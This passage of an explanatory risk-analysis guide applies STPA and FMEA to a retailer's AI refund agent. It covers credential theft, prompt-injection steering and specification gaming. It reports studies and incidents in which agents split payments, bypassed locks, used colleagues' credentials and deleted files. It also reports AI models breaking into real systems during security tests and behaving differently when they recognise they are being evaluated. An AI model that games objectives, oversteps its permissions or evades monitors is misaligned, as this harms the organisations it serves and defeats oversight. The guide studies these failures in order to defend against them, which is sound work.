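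Only five requirements needed rules on data flow or tool order. All five came from the medical-records agent, the only one of the three agents for which the researchers had used STPA to find requirements, so the number may be low partly because policy writers don't always think to include such requirements. The retailer could begin with simple checks at the payment interface and use data-flow rules only for the path from the order database to outgoing mail.

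### Failures between agents

When a workflow has several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the receiving agent has little reason to doubt it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of lorries. Only the first agent made a mistake, and a check between agents that flagged any tenfold jump in a forecast would have kept the error from spreading.

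A true message can do similar damage if two agents understand it differently. In another of the paper's examples, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation has been repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. At the retailer, a refund agent might mark a claim "approved", meaning the customer is entitled to the money, and a separate mail agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way. Fixed status codes with written definitions would be safer here than free text.

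Agents can also pass work back and forth. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which agents repeatedly replan and hand over ambiguous tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some parts then fail, agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true. Suppose the refund agent sends unclear claims to a policy agent told to return anything without enough detail. A claim could go back and forth while the customer waits, even though both agents are following their instructions. The retailer could count handovers and send a case to a clerk after, say, the third.

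A second agent that checks the first offers less protection than it appears to, because the two may share weaknesses. Suppose each makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or about one every two or three days at 1,000 cases a day. If they always erred on the same cases, both would be wrong in 20 cases a day, and the checker would catch none of the first agent's errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the risk of shared weaknesses is greatest when the agents use the same model, but different models may also share training data and design.

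Evidence from a different task suggests that using different models doesn't solve the problem. *Taxi* (2026) compared four models from three companies as they judged 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one code repository, but without it there were still 309, compared with an expected 65. Some of those warnings may have been hard to judge, or the answer key may have been wrong. An error that both agents make because a case is hard harms the retailer as much as one caused by a shared flaw in their training, so the check should use something other than a model's opinion wherever possible, such as the payment record.

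Agents with separate goals can also undermine each other. In a third invented example from the same paper on multi-agent risk, a stock agent and a pricing agent both learn that demand for old games consoles will soon surge. The stock agent places huge orders based on the current price, while the pricing agent raises that price by 250%, and the consoles do not sell. A table of unsafe commands for either agent would be incomplete unless it also included the other agent's commands.

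### What STPA and FMEA each contribute

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods such as FMEA found and many more, at a much lower cost. They advocate the method, and other studies are less one-sided.

Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) found that STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than FMEA, but took inexperienced analysts longer. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) found that STPA with its security extension could reveal more hazards than a method derived from FMEA, but could take more time. Teikari's review of methods for nuclear control systems notes that STPA has found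 faults that traditional methods had missed in some systems.

It seems that STPA often finds more, but the claim that it costs less is doubtful for a team new to it. None of these studies examined an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate nevertheless recommends STPA for agents because it considers analyzing components separately insufficient.

Automating the analysis changes the work more than it reduces it. Hong and colleagues used an automated STPA tool on the medical-records agent and received 5,138 candidate requirements. At one minute each, a person would need almost 86 hours to read them. The researchers sampled 4%. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies several hazards, including a report that is issued with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

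A system as small as the refund agent takes little manual work to analyze. The agent's four actions that change something, the supervisor's approvals and the managers' policy changes make six commands. Checking each for the four kinds of unsafe command gives 24 questions. Bringing the warehouse, the payments team and the refund clerks together is harder, but the analysis needs all three because none of them alone would know that damaged kettles trigger both a replacement and a refund.

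FMEA is better suited to the plain faults. The retailer can use its worksheet to record what happens if the courier's dates change format, how often that occurs, and how anyone would notice. STPA does not provide likelihoods, and Leveson and Thomas doubt that probabilities of failure make sense for software or people at all. The retailer still needs some estimate of frequency to decide what to fix first, and it can get one for the agent's errors from its trial on past cases.

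The retailer could therefore do a short STPA early in the design and use the resulting rules to decide which checks to build. Each check then becomes a part in the FMEA, with its own failure modes. For example, the rule against refunding a replaced kettle depends on the warehouse's replacement records reaching the order database promptly. If they arrive only overnight, the agent can still refund a kettle whose replacement left the warehouse that morning.

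## What can an intruder do with an agent's credentials?

The payment interface can check a refund against the order, but it identifies the sender only by a credential and normally accepts any request with a valid one. Anyone who can use the agent's credential can therefore act as the agent.

### Theft, steering and impersonation

In the simplest case, an intruder copies the credential and uses it from another computer. This bypasses the agent's instructions and any checks in the software around it, leaving only the limits that the receiving systems enforce. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys are vulnerable to theft when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

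An intruder can also use an agent's credentials without stealing them, by steering the agent through prompt injection or through a compromised tool that returns instructions along with its results. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent twelve months testing agents in use. Its most reliable way in was to plant instructions in outside content. Some of its attacks began with a piece of incoming text and ended in data theft, with no human involvement after the agent had started. If an instruction reaches the agent's memory, the intruder may not have to inject it again.

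Finally, another program can impersonate the agent. It may use a stolen key, but it doesn't need one if the receiving system accepts a name or a role without proof. Microsoft describes a compromised agent claiming permissions it doesn't have and the coordinating agent granting them. If the retailer's mail agent sent customers' addresses to anything that called itself "refund agent", an intruder could get them just by using that name.

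A later section covers PocketOS, where the agent itself misused a credential that it had found.

### Why the logs look normal

A log usually records which credential or name came with a request, and in all three situations that is the agent's.

| Situation | What the log shows | What could reveal the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The agent's identity and a valid credential | An unfamiliar network address, or a payment with no matching case |
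| Steered agent | The agent's identity, its usual address and an open case | Evidence in the case that doesn't support the action |
| Impersonator | The agent's name | No proof of identity, or no matching entry in the agent's own log |

Steering is the hardest to spot because the agent did make the payment, so every entry is true. The Directorate adds that monitoring software learns what normal behaviour looks like, so it may miss an intruder who acts under a trusted identity.

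Comparing an agent's log with the access log of the system it uses can help reveal an intruder, because the agent's log does not record requests that someone else makes with its credentials. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an invented training exercise from a consultancy, concerns a support agent at a hotel-booking company. The agent's log shows 214 changes to the records of 19 customers, all under one ambiguously worded ticket. Staff first suspect that the ticket tricked the agent, and later that a new model version is to blame. They then find in the access log of the company's internal interface that someone used the same credential from an outside address to export every hotel's guest records, almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed.

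The retailer should therefore match each payment in the payment provider's log with an action in the agent's log, and keep both logs where someone with the agent's credential can't alter them.

### A confused deputy in procurement

The Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in that agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments without triggering any alerts.

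The agent here is a confused deputy. The attacker has no right to approve a payment, but the financial system checks the agent's permissions, which are valid. The audit log correctly records that the procurement agent approved the payment, so the attack takes longer to discover.

Because the agent reads the minor tool's output, the analyst should rate a compromise of the tool by the worst action the agent could take after reading that output. An FMEA that examined the tool by itself would probably give it a low severity. With a currency converter, for example, the worst result would seem to be a wrong price.

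The Directorate recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. In this case, one agent could read suppliers' messages and draft payments, and another could submit them. The split would achieve little if the second agent submitted every draft unchecked. Before it submits a payment, ordinary software should compare the bank account in the draft with the one in the supplier's record, which neither agent can edit.

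### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, intruders used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The companies kept their customer records in Salesforce and had connected Drift to it. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Because the intruders used the tokens directly, the thefts would have succeeded even if the chat agent had resisted every prompt injection.

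Google believes the intruders mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. They also deleted the query jobs they had run, but this did not affect the logs, so the victims could still investigate.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. At first, only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce seemed to be at risk. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Because the e-mail tokens had narrow permissions, the intruders could open only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company.

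The stolen tokens apparently still worked weeks after the theft. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, more than five weeks before the first known use of the tokens. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived access tokens give little protection against a thief who also has the refresh token.

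### Exposed keys at OpenClaw

The 1,800 OpenClaw installations that leaked credentials in early 2026 were open to the same direct misuse. Microsoft also reports 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. These figures measure opportunities for theft rather than losses, which could be small or large depending on what each key gave access to.

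A plugin that runs alongside an agent can often read whatever the agent's software can read. The retailer could keep its payment credential in a separate service that adds it to each outgoing request, so that neither the model nor a plugin handles it. A malicious plugin could not then copy the credential, but it might still get the agent to request a payment.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking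 for a new job. After several rounds of fake interviews, they sent him a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. They emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it.

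Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reports no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. A private key is the secret that authorises transfers from a wallet. It seems the attackers didn't need to copy the keys because they could make the signing service use them. An intruder could likewise use the retailer's payment credential without copying it if the service holding it accepted any request from inside the company.

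How much AI contributed is disputed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the hijacked tool was new. He says the rest relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and adds, "None of it required a model." Other security experts suspect that the attackers used AI to research their targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this, Constantin (2026) notes in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. Landymore (2026) instead blames employees' own use of AI in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means writing software by giving instructions to an AI.

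Segal and the other experts could both be right, because attackers can use AI for work that doesn't require it. The headline is harder to reconcile with reports that the attackers got in through a compromised download and a fake interview.

The hijacked tool's importance is also uncertain. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, and neither Segal nor Constantin explains how the tool helped them reach the next two computers. They might have reached them without it. An analyst should still give such a tool its own row on the worksheet, because anyone who takes over an employee's computer can probably use every AI tool that the employee can.

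### Calculating the damage

The most an intruder can take with a payment credential depends on the size and speed of the payments, the time until someone revokes the credential, and any cap on the total:

maximum loss = amount per payment × payments per second × seconds until revocation, or the cap if that is lower

If the retailer had put its $200 limit only in the agent's instructions, a thief with the agent's credentials could bypass it by sending requests straight to the payment interface. In the design described earlier, the payment interface rejects any payment over $200, but it checks each payment separately. A thief who made one $200 payment a second could still move $720,000 in an hour (200 × 3,600).

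A daily cap of $60,000, enforced by the payment system, would stop the theft after 300 payments, or five minutes. The table compares the cap with a limit on the number of payments. The figures are illustrative and assume that no legitimate payments use up part of the allowance.

| Enforced by the payment system | Loss after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per payment | $60,000 | $720,000 | $8,640,000 |
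| The same, with at most 100 payments an hour | $20,000 | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| The same, with at most $60,000 a day | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| All three limits | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The hourly limit gives staff about two hours to act before the thief reaches the daily cap. The cap should cover any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, a thief who started at 11:55 p.m. could take $120,000 in ten minutes.

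The size of the cap is a compromise between limiting theft and allowing genuine refunds. If genuine refunds come to $36,000 on an ordinary day, a $60,000 cap leaves a reasonable margin, but refunds might double after Christmas and reach the cap without any theft. A thief who reaches the cap also stops refunds to genuine customers until someone intervenes.

It is easy to underestimate how long stolen credentials will work before someone revokes them. Drift's tokens worked for twelve days after the first known theft, and the Binance thieves emptied the first five wallets in four minutes. Without an hourly limit, four minutes of access would cost the retailer $48,000, and a person is unlikely to notice and respond that quickly.

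An intruder who steers the agent does damage more slowly because the agent works at its own pace. If it can handle 1,250 cases a day and makes one payment in each, the intruder could extract at most $250,000 a day, or about $10,400 an hour. The intruder would also have to send a convincing e-mail for each case, unless a note planted in the agent's memory affected them all.

Stolen data needs a separate calculation because nobody can recover it. One of the queries Google published from the Drift case requested up to 10,000 support records. Fifty queries of that size would copy the records of 500,000 customers. If the order database limited the agent's credential to reading 3,000 records a day, about three per case, a thief who went unnoticed for twelve days would get at most 36,000.

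The Drift thieves searched for passwords, so the analyst should also search everything the credential can read for other credentials, add whatever those open, and repeat until nothing new turns up. The refund agent can read the whole support mailbox, so one old message containing the warehouse system's password would extend the damage to the warehouse.

### What each control changes

| Control | What it changes | Main cost | What it doesn't stop |
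|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Which agent the logs point to, and how much staff have to shut off | More credentials to manage | Misuse of that agent's own permissions |
| Narrow permissions | What an intruder can reach | Unusual cases go to a clerk | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen copy works | The agent depends on a service that issues new ones | Steering, or a very fast theft |
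| Check at each request | Whether an old approval still counts | Rules to maintain, and another service that can fail | A plausible request in a real case |
| Caps | The largest possible loss | Genuine refunds stop on busy days | Repeated losses below the cap |
| Revocation | How long the misuse continues | Interrupted service and perhaps lost evidence | Anything the intruder has already done |

Separate identities matter most after something has gone wrong. If the refund agent and the marketing agent share a key, staff can't tell from the log which of them made a payment, and revoking the key stops both. Agents also need to prove their identities. Microsoft recommends issuing each agent a verifiable credential when it is set up and rejecting any role that an agent merely claims to have. This blocks impersonators but not a steered agent, because its credential is valid.

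Short-lived credentials offer only limited protection. An intruder making one $200 payment a second could still steal $180,000 with a credential that expires after 15 minutes. Short expiry times alone do not prevent steering, because the agent receives a fresh credential whenever it needs one and uses it as the intruder wants. The Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need. That could help against steering if the issuing service also required an open case and an approved claim, but the protection would come from that check rather than the expiry time.

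The Directorate also recommends that a central service decide on every request, and that agents prove their identity again before each privileged action. If the proof requires a key that never leaves secure hardware, a copied token is useless on its own. At an illustrative 50 milliseconds per check, eight steps would add only 0.4 seconds to a case. The bigger drawback is that the agent must stop whenever the central service is down. If the retailer let requests through unchecked during an outage, an intruder would have a reason to cause one.

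To defend against steering, the retailer has to rely mainly on narrow permissions, caps and checks that no e-mail can influence, such as the original-card rule suggested earlier. Even with that rule, a dishonest customer could steer the agent into refunding their own order.

Revoking a credential works only if staff find every copy of it. In Synergetic Solutions' exercise, company policy was to replace credentials every 90 days, but nobody had listed the agent's, which still worked after eight months. When staff went to revoke it, they found a second credential with the same name, created eleven days earlier through a former contractor's account. Revoking only the first would have left the second working, but revoking both at once could have destroyed a lead. If the retailer continuously copies its logs to a separate system, it can revoke a payment credential immediately and lose less evidence.

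The interruption can be expensive. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals after the theft, and later rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. A retailer can limit the disruption by arranging for clerks to pay refunds under their own credentials and rehearsing the change before launch.

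Staff can't revoke a credential until they know something is wrong. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's test on a work laptop has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The promise costs almost nothing, and it could shorten the time until revocation more than any change to the credential.

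## Can you foresee an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way?

Caps and narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with the refund agent, but the agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody is attacking it. Sometimes the harmful action serves the objective the retailer set. As with the replaced kettle, no part has failed, so an FMEA can easily miss the problem.

### Mistakes, misunderstandings, gaming and overreach

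Four different problems can lead an agent to do the wrong thing, and each needs its own remedy. The examples are illustrative.

| Problem | What happens at the retailer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent reads a 30-day return limit as 60 days | Software that compares the dates |
| Misunderstood instruction | A manager writes "clear the old cases", meaning answer them, and the agent closes them unanswered | A more precise instruction, or a question before acting |
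| Specification gaming | Told to keep closing times short, the agent pays claims without checking them | A measure closer to the purpose |
| Overreach | A $260 refund needs a supervisor, who is away, so the agent makes two payments of $130 | A limit on the total for each order, and a permitted way to stop |

Specification gaming means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Every part would still work and uptime would improve, so the agent's performance report would look excellent. The organisation might learn of the problem only when an attacker exploited a flaw that one of the missing updates would have fixed.

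Overreach means going beyond the task, often to remove an obstacle. If an administrator had locked the update setting and the agent unlocked it, that would be overreach as well as gaming. The PocketOS deletion also began when an agent met an obstacle. An agent can overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as an unrequested call to an airport, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Data overreach leaves no wrong payment to find, so the retailer would have to check the access logs for it.

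### How often agents exceed their instructions

The best evidence comes from coding agents. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions and found that the agent acted beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of the episodes in which a developer objected, or about once every 12 or 13 sessions. Episodes in which the agent broke instructions were nearly four times as common. Where the record showed that someone had resolved the problem, the developer had to ask for the correction 91% of the time, so the retailer shouldn't expect an agent to notice its own overreach.

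Some of the variation depends on the software around the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products 500 harmless tasks, each with something nearby that the agent should have left alone. In one task, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords, and three of the four products deleted the passwords. Across all the tasks, agents went out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the three products that let them act freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in one product and 1.1% in another.

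OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. A retailer might therefore reduce overreach more by changing when the agent has to ask than by changing the model.

Agents act in unintended ways much more often when an obstacle blocks their task. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user. When a file the agent needed to edit was locked, the three models tested got round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the user only asked questions, the models still edited files in 6 to 31, though some of those edits affected only comments or documents. The models used a colleague's credentials in 1 to 6, which is probably too low a figure because in some sessions the agent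 never came across the credentials.

An unexplained lock could be a fault, so the first result doesn't show that the models were knowingly defying anyone. But in one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a marker as deliberate protection and removed it. The model described each step as a routine repair, so the log looks like ordinary maintenance.

Newer models do not always stay closer to their instructions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the rates remained low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

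### When Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet.

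In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

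The other cases went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it continued.
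- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later. It had no way to do so, and went on to break into outside systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, but the September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

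The finding about concealment applies only to these four cases. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

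TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also breached an outside company's systems during a security test. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and more safeguards are running. A refund agent will probably never publish a malicious package. But Anthropic also tested models on ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. During training, Mythos 5 also paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it concluded, correctly, that the environment was a sandbox. The safety of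 a payment agent should not depend on the model judging this correctly.

The differences between models may come partly from training. Anthropic had tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked it. It did not use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, which staff found more usable, but now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. The retailer cannot see such choices, and a new version of the same model could respond to obstacles quite differently.

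### A procedure for anticipating unintended strategies

Suppose the retailer judges its refund agent by how quickly it closes cases. This measure can affect the agent's behavior even if the retailer never trains a model. For example, the agent's instructions may mention the measure, or staff may try several versions of the instructions and keep the one under which the agent closes cases fastest.

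The team first writes the purpose next to the measure. The purpose might be that every customer receives what they are owed under the policy without having to write twice. The measure is the average time from the first message to closure, which does not show whether the decision was right.

Next, the team asks what would satisfy the measure and defeat the purpose. The agent could:

- pay every claim below $200 without checking it;
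- refuse any claim that lacks a photograph, instead of asking for one;
- close a case while waiting for the customer and open a new one when they reply;
- pass every slow case to a clerk, if a handover counts as closure.

Refund clerks are useful here, because people judged by the same measure may already have found some of these shortcuts.

The team can then estimate what each strategy would cost. Suppose 600 of the day's 1,000 claims are valid and the average refund is $60. Paying every claim would cost $60,000 instead of the correct $36,000, so the retailer would lose $24,000 a day. The daily cap of $60,000 suggested earlier would not prevent this. Meanwhile, the average closing time might fall from five minutes to one.

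A second measure helps if it covers what the first one misses. Counting customers who write again would reveal hasty refusals but not overpayments. A clerk has to recheck a random sample of closed cases to find those. The team should also ask how the agent could score well on each new measure in an unintended way, because it could reduce repeat messages by paying everyone.

The third step is to ask what the agent could do when something blocks it. The map of tools and credentials already shows which permissions the agent has, so the team can check whether any of them would let it remove each obstacle.

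| Obstacle | How the agent could get round it | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor answers a request to refund more than $200 | Split the payment | Apply the limit to the total refunded on each order |
| The payment interface rejects an amount above the recorded price | Raise the price in the order database | Remove the permission to change orders |
| The policy requires a photograph | Write a note that the customer sent one | Have software check for the file |
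| The agent's own credential stops working | Use a clerk's password from the support mailbox | Remove the agent's access to old messages |

The agent also needs a permitted way to stop, such as handing the case to a clerk. That handover should count neither as a quick closure, which would reward giving up, nor as a failure, which would reward bypassing the obstacle. The Opus 4.6 incident shows the danger of leaving an agent with a task it can neither finish nor abandon.

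Fourth, the team lists side effects that must not occur, no matter how they affect the measure. For an uptime agent, the list would include disabling security updates. The refund agent must not change a recorded price, send money to anyone except the person who paid, delete a customer's message, or alter its own instructions.

Putting the list in the instructions helps. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against changing locked files, two of the three models stopped bypassing the lock entirely. The third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned, "I need to work around it." *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies real incidents, includes one in which a coding agent from the software company Replit ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. The retailer should therefore also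 enforce the most serious prohibitions in software.

Finally, the team uses a copy of the retailer's systems to run tasks that are impossible within the rules. One might be a valid $260 claim from an angry customer while the supervisor is away. The correct result is an unpaid case in a clerk's queue, but a test that only counts completed tasks would record this as a failure. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) points out that when instructions are vague and the potential damage is large, declining to guess is often the safe outcome.

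The wording of these tests can hide the problem. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, the share of 76 scenarios in which one model acted out of scope rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that also varied other features, so it depends heavily on the task. The team should run some cases without reminding the agent of the rule being tested.

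The realism of the tests also matters. Lim and Neo had a language model compare their continued sessions with real ones, and it picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked untouched sessions 43% of the time and tests invented from scratch 29% of the time. The retailer could likewise start from real past cases and introduce the obstacle partway through.

These tests also help fill in the worksheet's likelihood column. If the agent meets an obstacle in 50 cases a day and gets round it in 4% of tests, the retailer can expect about two workarounds a day. If the agent never gets round it in 300 different tests, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 1%, or one workaround every two days. Both estimates assume that the agent behaves the same way in live use as in the tests.

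### Can tests reveal enough?

People disagree about how far to rely on that assumption. One view is that scenario lists and tests can reveal much of this behaviour before launch. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and a language model expanded these to 1,072. In one, a user presses an agent to close a building permit although the records show that a fire inspection is still outstanding, and the agent closes it. Across 12 agents, a language model judged the behaviour unsafe in an average of 47.1% of episodes. The simulated user deliberately pushed the agents to cut corners, so this isn't the rate to expect in normal work, but the results show that a list of scenarios can expose many failures.

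Tests can also show how models differ. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

The opposing view is that permissions must limit what agents can do, because agents can behave differently under test and no list of possible failures is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. According to the news site Transformer, references to being evaluated appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in its predecessor's, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research doubted how much its own tests could show. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, partly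 because it had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

Some test results are still useful when the agent knows it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Anthropic is more cautious about its own recreated incidents, because the models that called them simulations were correct. The case for taking bad results seriously seems stronger, since Mythos 5 also justified its behaviour by calling the situation a simulation when the systems were real. A clean result is harder to interpret, since the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

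The two views lead people to fill in the worksheet differently. Someone who trusts the tests enters the measured rate as the likelihood and may accept a dangerous permission if the rate is low. Someone who doesn't trust them assumes the agent will eventually do the worst its permissions allow, and asks whether it needs each permission. The Directorate takes the second approach and advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

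Even if the agent never paid a wrong account in 300 tests, the retailer could still adopt the original-card rule suggested earlier and send customers with expired cards to a clerk. At ten minutes each, 20 such customers a day would take three hours and 20 minutes of staff time. That seems worthwhile to rule out the largest transfers to strangers.

Permissions have limits, though. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions banned internet access, but the technical barrier was missing. The retailer therefore has to test that each barrier works, as well as how the agent behaves behind it. Permissions also cannot distinguish a valid $60 refund from an invalid one that the agent paid to save time. Blocking small payments would defeat the agent's purpose, so the retailer still needs the list of unintended strategies and the clerk's random checks.

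The clerk should look at the records before reading the agent's explanation. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

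## How do you rank the failures?

The retailer now has more findings than it can act on at once, including gaps in the map, error rates, outages, stolen credentials and shortcuts the agent might take. To compare them, the team has to put them in the same form, score them and check that the resulting order makes sense.

### From findings to rows

A finding such as "the courier's dates are unreliable" is hard to rank because it leaves out what goes wrong. As Barsalou notes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022), the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which step the analyst is examining. A changed date format is a failure mode of the courier's connection, but it is a cause if the agent then refuses a valid return. For the refund agent, it makes sense to name the failure by what the agent does wrong, because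 the agent's action is what harms a customer or the accounts. Barsalou recommends using a noun and a verb in the name, as in "agent refuses valid return".

When a failure mode has several causes that differ in frequency or controls, each cause needs its own row. For example, an agent might issue the same wrong refund because it misread a policy or because it followed a planted instruction.

### Using published lists to find omissions

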